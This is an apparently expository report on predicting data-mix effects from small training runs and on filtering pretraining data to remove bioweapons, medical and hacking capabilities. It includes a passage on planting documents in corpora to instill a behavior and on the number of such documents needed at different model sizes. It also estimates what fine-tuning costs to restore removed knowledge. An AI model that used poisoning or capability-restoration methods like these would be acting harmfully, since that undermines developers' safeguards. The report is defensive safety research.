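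Marin also publishes forecasts of its large runs before they start, but mostly of loss. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that two earlier models, with 129 and 67 billion weights, finished within 1% of their predicted loss. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the scaling laws from another set of Marin models predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%.

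This impressive record shows that small runs can predict the loss for a given recipe, but it does not test the regression's forecast of which mix is best. Testing that directly would require training another large model on a different mix. Even then, comparing the two models' losses would not show which mix is better, because some text is easier to predict. Dial notes that the 67-billion-weight model's mix contained more code, which lowered its loss, so its loss is not directly comparable with the other model's.

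Even a 1% error in predicted loss can matter. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a rise of 0.03 in the loss of a billion-weight model accompanied a drop of about 2% on benchmarks. For a model with a loss of 2, a 1% error is 0.02, or two-thirds of that rise.

The team used runs 300 times smaller to predict the 535-billion-weight model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts many kinds of text. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena calls this prediction a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. The team did change the data mix partway through, so a better result than predicted could reflect improvements made during the run as well as an error in the forecast.

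### How often small runs pick the better corpus

To test decisions about data made from small runs, researchers need to train the larger model on every candidate corpus, including the ones the small runs rejected. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this by training 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to a billion weights, and three random seeds. They tested whether the corpus that won at a small size also won at a billion weights, based on the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

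Models with 150 million weights correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. Every model trained on 100 tokens per weight, so each small run took only about 2% of the compute of a billion-weight run. About 60 of the predictions were wrong, but some of these errors probably matter little. For some corpora, repeated billion-weight runs had a standard deviation as high as 2 points on most benchmarks, so many pairs may be nearly tied. The 80% figure counts a mistake between two nearly equal corpora the same as a mistake between a good one and a bad one.

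In principle, a forecaster can do better by training several sizes on each corpus and extending the trends. Magnusson and colleagues first predicted loss from compute C, then accuracy from loss L:

L = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

Fitting a trend across several small model sizes can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, which a ranking at a single size can't. But none of the eight versions tested led to better decisions than a single-size ranking for the same compute. Estimating the extra numbers may have added as much error as the trends removed.

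One reason small trials rank corpora wrongly is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Trials usually use the same rate for every corpus, while the developer of a full-size model tunes it to the chosen data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the web corpus DCLM with a version that had more duplicates removed. DCLM gave better results than that version at one common learning rate but worse results at a slightly higher one.

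They explain the reversal by considering a single training step. With learning rate η,

change in test loss ≈ −η · a + (η²/2) · c,

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the test text and c is the curvature along it. Suppose a is 3 and c is 20 for one corpus, and a is 2 and c is 4 for another. At a rate of 0.01, the first corpus lowers the loss by 0.029 and the second by 0.020. At a rate of 0.2, the first lowers it by 0.20 and the second by 0.32. The curvature term grows with the square of the rate, so it can reverse the order.

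Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. With this change, the rank correlation across 23 corpora between models with 125 million weights and carefully tuned models with a billion weights rose above 0.95. This is probably the best simple improvement to the method so far, although the result is for loss on text from the Pile. A model trained at such a low rate also learns less, so it may be of little use for forecasting skills.

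Repetition can also change the ranking. Suppose a bucket holds 20 billion tokens and makes up 1% of the mix. A trial run of 5 billion tokens uses a small part of it, but a run of 18 trillion tokens goes through the bucket nine times. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments with models of up to 9 billion weights in which unfiltered text overtook filtered text once training had repeated the filtered text too often. Researchers can imitate this repetition in a trial run by shrinking each bucket in proportion to the run's length.

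### Why learning can switch on abruptly

All these methods assume that a small model benefits at least a little from data that would help a large one. Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing educational web pages with invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in varied wording.

Accuracy for a model with 70 million weights and 320,000 biographies stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mix, and climbed steadily once they passed 30%. Accuracy for a model with 410 million weights and 1.28 million biographies was near zero at 30% and about 80% at 40%. Increasing model size while keeping the share of biographies fixed produced similar jumps. The jumps also appeared in the loss, so they did not come just from grading answers as right or wrong.

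The smaller model had room for the biographies. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store about two bits per weight, so this model could hold about 140 million bits. That is more than 400 bits per person, far more than five such details require.

Gu and colleagues argue that the model could lower its loss more by using that capacity for something else. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mix, so an ideal model uses each bit of capacity where it lowers that average most. This resembles packing a bag by taking the items with the highest value per kilogram first.

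Storing one bit about a person lowers the average loss in proportion to f, the frequency of that person's details in the mix. The value of a bit used for web text changes as the model grows. The first bits capture patterns that help with nearly every sentence, and later ones capture rarer details. If web loss follows a scaling law in the capacity M,

web loss = C + A · M^(−α),

then one more bit lowers it by about A · α · M^(−α−1), which shrinks as M grows.

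As long as this value is greater than f, the model does best by using all its capacity for web text and none for the biographies. When it falls below f, the biographies become the better use of the next bit. Every biography is equally frequent, so they all become worth learning at the same point, and accuracy rises abruptly. When biographies are a small part of the mix, setting the two values equal gives

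threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

From the loss on web text, the researchers estimated α to be 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They then trained models on biographies that appeared at varying frequencies and measured an exponent of 1.152. At the measured exponent, a model ten times larger should learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

The theory assumes that the model has trained for long enough and that the facts share no information with the web text. Real facts overlap with other text and vary in difficulty, so a mixed source such as Wikipedia may show a gradual rise instead of a jump. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how frequent real facts are. The frequency threshold generally fell as models grew in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, but at different rates.

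This is a serious problem for regressions based on small runs. If every trial model is below the threshold for a bucket, the regression will assign the bucket no value, and the developer may drop text that the full-size model would have learned from. The same could happen with skills. When Gu and colleagues replaced the documents mentioning slopes in a mathematics corpus with worked examples of calculating a slope, models also acquired that skill abruptly.

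Raising the frequency of each fact can bring it above the threshold. In one experiment with the 410-million-weight model, discarding 44% of the biographies and repeating the rest more often raised accuracy from near zero to 40%, but discarding only 37.5% left it near zero. Adding short summaries of real biographies, amounting to 30% of the length of the original text, also increased the number of facts learned by a factor of about 20.

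### Number of exposures or share of the mix?

For a model of fixed size, these experiments suggest that the biographies' share of the mix matters more than the number of times the model sees each one. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, the researchers trained the 70-million-weight model 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy was still near zero. This is consistent with Chang, Park and colleagues' finding that models forget facts between exposures, because a longer run adds exposures without bringing them closer together.

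A 2025 finding seems to suggest the opposite. Researchers planted documents in pretraining corpora to instill a particular behavior, and found that the number needed stayed nearly constant across model sizes. Because the larger models trained on more text, the planted documents made up a smaller share of their data.

The two results may be compatible, because the threshold share falls as models grow. Suppose a developer increases the corpus in proportion to the size of the model. Then

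documents needed = threshold frequency × corpus size ∝ M/M^1.152 = M^(−0.152).

For a model ten times larger, the share needed falls by a factor of 14, but the number of documents falls by only about 30%. The capacity argument would therefore predict a roughly constant number of documents. The match could be a coincidence, since the theory concerns stored facts rather than planted behaviors. A planted behavior may also be unusually easy to learn if it depends on a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus.

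Researchers could separate the explanations by adding more ordinary text while keeping the model size and the number of planted documents fixed. The behavior should disappear at some point if the planted documents' share of the corpus matters, and should still appear if only their count does. Until this is tested, a tiny share of harmful text in the corpus should not reassure the developer of a large model.

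The falling threshold may also help explain why BLOOM-176B learned some facts that have only about ten relevant documents in its corpus. BLOOM has about 2,500 times as many weights as the smallest of Gu and colleagues' biography models discussed here, so the law would make its threshold frequency about 8,000 times lower. This is only a rough check, because it extends the law far beyond the models used to fit it.

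Image models may have similar thresholds. Verma and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, estimated that a text-to-image model needs hundreds of training images to imitate a person's face or an artist's style. They compared subjects within finished models instead of retraining with more or fewer images, so other differences between famous and obscure subjects could have affected the estimates. The capacity argument suggests that a threshold measured for one model may not apply to a larger model or a different dataset.

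### Behaviors that small models can't show

A trial run is uninformative if every small model scores at chance, because the differences in score between corpora are then mostly noise. In DataDecide, this happened with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Only checkpoints of the billion-weight models themselves predicted how the corpora would rank on BoolQ better than guessing. ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful predictions with about 100,000 times less compute. For HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, extra compute made little difference at first, then improved the predictions steadily.

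Measuring the probability a model gives to the right answer can improve the forecast, because it shows learning that accuracy misses. If training raises that probability from 5% to 10%, the model may still choose a wrong answer, so its accuracy doesn't change. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora by this probability, they identified the better corpus 80% of the time on two programming tests, up from about chance. With this kind of measure, small runs using 0.01% of the target compute were enough to predict the better corpus more than 80% of the time on five benchmarks, including MMLU.

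It's less clear that this measures the skill itself. The total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong, often predicted the better corpus about as well. Small runs may mainly detect that a corpus contains text on the right subject, much as a word count would. This can still identify the better corpus, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on it will be able to do the task.

The more sensitive measure did not help predict the number of problems solved on two mathematics tests. Small runs could predict which corpus would make a billion-weight model assign a higher probability to the right answers, but not which would make it solve more problems. To predict that, a developer would need larger trial runs or an easier test of the same skill.

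Some patterns carry over from small runs to larger models. In one study, the phases that small models went through in learning to compare entities also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the small models needed synthetic examples to learn the skill, so small runs on natural text alone would not have shown that larger models could learn it.

Dispositions are harder still to forecast, because many realistic tests require a capable model. A model that can't use email or plan several steps ahead will not blackmail anyone, whatever its corpus contains about AI. Tice and colleagues had to use multiple-choice questions for this reason. Even when a small model can take the test, the effect of the training data may be much weaker than in a large one, as it was for the comments Minder and colleagues added to their corpus. The effect of filtering can also change with scale.

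Benchmark scores can't replace these tests. Matlin and colleagues recommend measuring the target skill, related skills, safety and general language ability separately for every change to the data, so that an unacceptable loss in one isn't missed because of a gain in another. If a safety behavior appears only in capable models, at least some trial runs have to be large enough for it to appear.

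## Removing training data to prevent a dangerous capability

A developer who expects a corpus to teach a model a dangerous skill can remove the relevant text before training. The main targets so far are hacking and knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and train them further. A short fine-tuning run can usually undo the refusals a model learned in post-training, but it cannot recover knowledge the model never learned.

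### From a named capability to a filtered corpus

The developer first has to name the capability and choose a test for it. Small research models are too weak to show a dangerous skill directly, so most researchers use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, tests harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. The developer also needs tests of related skills worth keeping, such as college biology.

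The next step is to label a sample of documents, train a classifier on them and run it over the corpus. The classifier gives each document a score, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. A common choice is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Choosing the filter with the highest F1 score can be the wrong choice for safety. A filter with 90% precision and 90% recall has an F1 of 0.90, while one with 60% precision and 99% recall has an F1 of 0.75. But the second filter leaves a tenth as many harmful documents in the corpus.

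Estimating how much a filter misses is hard because harmful documents are rare. If someone reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter kept and finds nothing harmful, up to 0.03% of the kept documents could still be harmful, which would be 90,000 in a corpus of 300 million. Reading documents that scored just below the threshold is more informative. Another option is to plant known harmful documents in the corpus and count how many the filter catches, but this works only if the planted documents resemble the unknown harmful ones.

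Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original. Both should train on the same amount of text, so the developer needs to replace whatever the filter removed. The developer then compares the two models on the target test and the nearby skills, and tries to restore the missing capability through fine-tuning and prompts.

### What the missed documents could teach

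The curve fitted earlier to BLOOM's TriviaQA results gives a rough idea of how good a filter has to be. Suppose 10,000 documents in the corpus support an answer.

| Documents removed | Documents left | Forecast accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 55% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 25% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 18% |

On this forecast, the model still answers correctly about a third of the time after a filter removes 99% of the documents. Accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of documents left, so each further improvement to the filter achieves less.

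Removing a whole topic can reduce recall more than the curve predicts. The curve compares common and rare facts in an ordinary corpus, where even a rare fact has plenty of related text around it. A topic filter also removes much of this indirect evidence, such as neighboring facts, background explanations and other mentions of the same names. When Cohen and colleagues replaced half the names in a corpus, recall fell further than the curve would have predicted. Filtering also leaves the surviving mentions further apart, so the model can forget more between them.

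A dangerous task also usually requires knowing more than one fact. If it requires five independent facts, a model that knows each with 55% probability will know all five about 5% of the time. At 34% each, it will know all five less than 0.5% of the time. A filter that looks weak on single questions could therefore have a much larger effect on the whole task.

Results may also be worse than the calculation predicts, because the documents a filter misses are not a random 1%. They may explain the subject in plain words that a list of technical terms doesn't contain, which could make them unusually good teaching material. Larger models also learn from fewer exposures. The calculation is most useful for deciding how much recall to aim for, and training a model is the only way to find out whether the filter worked.

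### Filtering biology out of a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, carried out the whole procedure with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first stage of their filter checked each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from 15,231 papers in the WMDP collection. Documents containing at least two of these terms went to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. The blocklist passed about 92% of the pretraining documents without further checks, so the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged.

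The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in the researchers' test sets, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The 98% is good evidence only for scientific papers. The blocklist had already flagged every web page in the test sets, so the test could not reveal any relevant web pages it missed.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the benchmark, WMDP-Bio, because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25% on either version. The general average in the table covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

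| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
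| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. On multiple choice they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because comparing the options still gave them clues. Filtering did little harm to general ability. The average score rose for three of the four filters, but much of the largest rise came from a 7-point gain at predicting the last word of a passage, which has little to do with biology. A rise or fall of a point or two between single training runs therefore means little.

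The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training protections. One of those protections is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

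Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was much easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in front of each one. The filtered models then answered well, as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking did impair this ability, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, which is a fair point about a single abstract but less reassuring when an agent can search for hundreds of papers and combine them.

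They also tried teaching the models false information by adding rewritten versions of the papers to midtraining. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the biology test. Even though the rewritten papers stated the wrong facts, they may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

### A good classifier that made a bad filter

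Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a wider target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had no labeled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

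One compromise was to run the small model first and have Claude check what it flagged. A model pretrained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Filtering with the small model alone worked better. A classifier's test score is only a forecast of how well it will filter, and here ranking the methods by test score gave the wrong order. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the machine-written test documents.

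With the small model as the filter, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. This is a real but modest effect. It also comes from one of several thresholds that Chen and colleagues tried, and they highlighted it after comparing the results, so the same threshold might do a little worse in a new run. And since even the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, the experiment can't show how much a filter would take away from a model that knows the subject well.

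### Removing passages instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents must either discard a long, mostly harmless article because of one bad paragraph or keep the whole article, including that paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models small enough for the experiment can learn some medicine and good tests of it already exist. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, which is about as close to medicine as the rest of the life sciences are to virology.

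To label single tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Goodfire used on preference data, and looked for features that respond to medical text. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. This captures whole phrases, such as an instruction to insert a catheter, as well as keywords. Running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a classifier with 224 million weights to predict these labels.

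The labels can be used in two ways. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Removal skips that training too, and also replaces the tokens with a placeholder. Masking keeps the sentence readable, but it lets the model use the medical words as context for predicting later tokens.

Rathi and Radford filtered varying shares of the tokens, from 3% to 50%, for models with 521 million weights. For any given loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology ability less than document filtering did. They also trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering.

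The figure of 7,000 probably lies outside the measured range. If compute grows with the square of model size, as it does when developers scale model and data together, the smallest model used only about 900 times less compute than the largest. The figure also comes from the loss on medical text, which masking or removing tokens directly affects. The question tests are therefore better evidence. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. In open-ended answers to health questions, the models with token filtering gave correct answers at most about a tenth as often. Their scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

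Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, measured against an unfiltered model of the same size. The filtered model still improves with size, but more slowly than the unfiltered one, which gains a great deal from the medical text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, because larger models learn from fewer examples and might learn the subject from the few that slip through.

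Randomly flipping even a small share of the labels made filtering much less effective, though further errors made less difference once the error rate was high. The best classifier in the study disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text along with much harmless text. A large enough model can learn most of the harmless skills from what remains, though this strategy lowered performance somewhat in every subject.

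Surprisingly, classifiers trained with one label per document or sentence could still pick out medical tokens, and they filtered only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. These coarser labels are useful for subjects where no autoencoder has suitable features. But all these classifiers identify text *about* medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest choosing tokens by influence scores instead, which might catch some of the indirect evidence.

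They also tested whether a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it. After training to refuse health questions, the model with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model with document filtering had trouble telling health questions from ordinary requests. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic language has sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for propensities, which a model can show without specific knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* describes another approach, which is to rewrite some harmful text with safer context and add examples of refusals.

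### The price of putting the knowledge back

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) tested how long the effects of filtering last in models that fill in missing parts of protein sequences, much as BERT fills in missing words. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models with 8 million to 3 billion weights.

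The filter weakened predictions about viral proteins but hardly affected those about other proteins. One test compares a model's ranking of mutations by their effects with laboratory measurements. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the rank correlation rose by 0.196 for viral proteins. With viral proteins removed from training, it rose by only 0.071. For other proteins the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. As in Rathi and Radford's experiment, the filter did more damage to larger models.

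The filter's effect was uneven across virus families, though. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, one accounted for about 78% of the decline in sequence prediction at the largest model size. The unfiltered model predicted that family best, which left the most room for a decline. For some other families, the filter had almost no effect on mutation ranking. An average over a whole topic can therefore hide parts of it where the filter had little effect.

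The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences. At every model size, this brought performance back to the level of the unfiltered models on average. The most expensive recovery, for the model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one GPU and cost between $47 and $79. The institute (AISI) described the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

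This result conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to, because the two papers measured attacks in different units. O'Brien and colleagues counted training steps and compared them with the few hundred that usually defeat post-training safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues counted dollars. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only about $50 in computing, so neither safeguard would stop someone who has the skills and the right data.

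There are still reasons to expect durability to differ between the two kinds of model, and the most important is probably the supply of data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, already in the format the model trains on. The text collection that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to build, including its test questions, and they expect genuinely dangerous text to be harder to assemble. Neither compute estimate includes the work of finding the data.

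The match between training and testing also matters. A protein model that trains on missing sequences is trained on almost exactly the task that the main test measures, while a language model that trains on scientific papers has to extract facts from long technical prose and use them to answer questions in another form. The protein team's fine-tuning runs also used more data, up to 1.3 billion tokens, which is about four times as many as the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used.

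The filtered protein models may also have kept much of the general skill. After fine-tuning on laboratory results for *non-viral* proteins, the largest one closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins. It still trailed an unfiltered model that had the same fine-tuning, so the missing data mattered. But it benefited from what it had learned about proteins in general, which a filter for viral data could not remove.

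Restoring the capability cost more in larger models. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring it in a protein model 100 times larger would cost between $5,000 and $8,000, which is still not a large obstacle for an organized group. This is a guess based on a few model sizes, with one training run for each. As a share of the original training, larger protein models needed more fine-tuning to recover, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less.

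In Rathi and Radford's tests, the type of filter also affected how hard it was to restore a removed ability. They compared filters with a leading unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Restoring the medical ability of their largest model took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

### Filtering hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

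According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a near-frontier model with about 3 trillion weights. The company wanted to keep the model's general coding ability without releasing open weights that would make attackers more capable.

On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without filtering, the new model would therefore have gained 57.5 points over the previous one, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth.

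Models can learn hacking from a great deal of indirect evidence. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find its bugs and work through a long task already has most of what it needs to attack software, and Moonshot deliberately kept those abilities. Biology was an easier target for filtering, because the tests mostly covered particular facts. A forecast that counted only documents about cyberattacks would have greatly overestimated the effect of removing them.

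The result also can't show how much of the 9.5 points came from the corpus, because Moonshot changed the reinforcement learning at the same time. A score near the top of a test isn't much evidence about harder attacks, since two models that score 81% and 90.5% on the same tasks could differ more, or less, on tasks that neither can do reliably.

### What else a filter removes

The strongest practical objection to filtering is that dangerous and useful science overlap. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, has explained why the company did not adopt filtering as its safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific material had little effect, and Wei expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. Models that can do their own research could also find much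 of the missing information. Anthropic preferred to monitor users' questions and the model's answers with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new attack.

A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that this account left out the details needed to judge it, such as how careful the filter was and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology. In that team's experience, such replacement prevented most of the damage to nearby knowledge. The same researcher proposed training two versions of a model, a filtered one for most people and one trained further on the removed text for registered biologists. Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion, and their experiments indicate that a developer could add the material back without retraining from scratch.

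Filtering makes more sense for a developer that releases its model's weights, because that developer can't monitor how people use it. A company that controls access can monitor conversations, so it has less to gain from filtering and more to lose if scientists find its model less useful. The published evidence doesn't establish how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness to scientists, because multiple-choice questions about college biology are a poor test of whether a model can help a working virologist. To measure the reduction, a developer would have to give filtered and unfiltered models real research tasks.

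A filter can also change things unrelated to its target. In 2022, OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data of DALL·E 2, its image generator, and found that models trained on the filtered data produced fewer images of women. The filter had removed more pictures of women than of men because pictures of women in the original data were more likely to be sexualized, and possibly also because the classifiers used for filtering were biased.

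A filter that removes slightly more of one group than another can unintentionally change the balance of a dataset. If a dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and the filter removes 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, women's share falls from 50% to 47.9%. OpenAI reduced this kind of shift by giving more weight in training to the remaining pictures that most resembled the removed ones.

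This effect is fairly easy to forecast, unlike many effects of filtering. A developer can count how often each group, topic, language and type of source appears in the corpus before and after filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, the blocklist alone would discard 8.4% of pretraining documents, and it includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics". Comparing the counts would show which harmless subjects lost the most text, and the developer could replace that text or adjust the threshold before paying for a training run.
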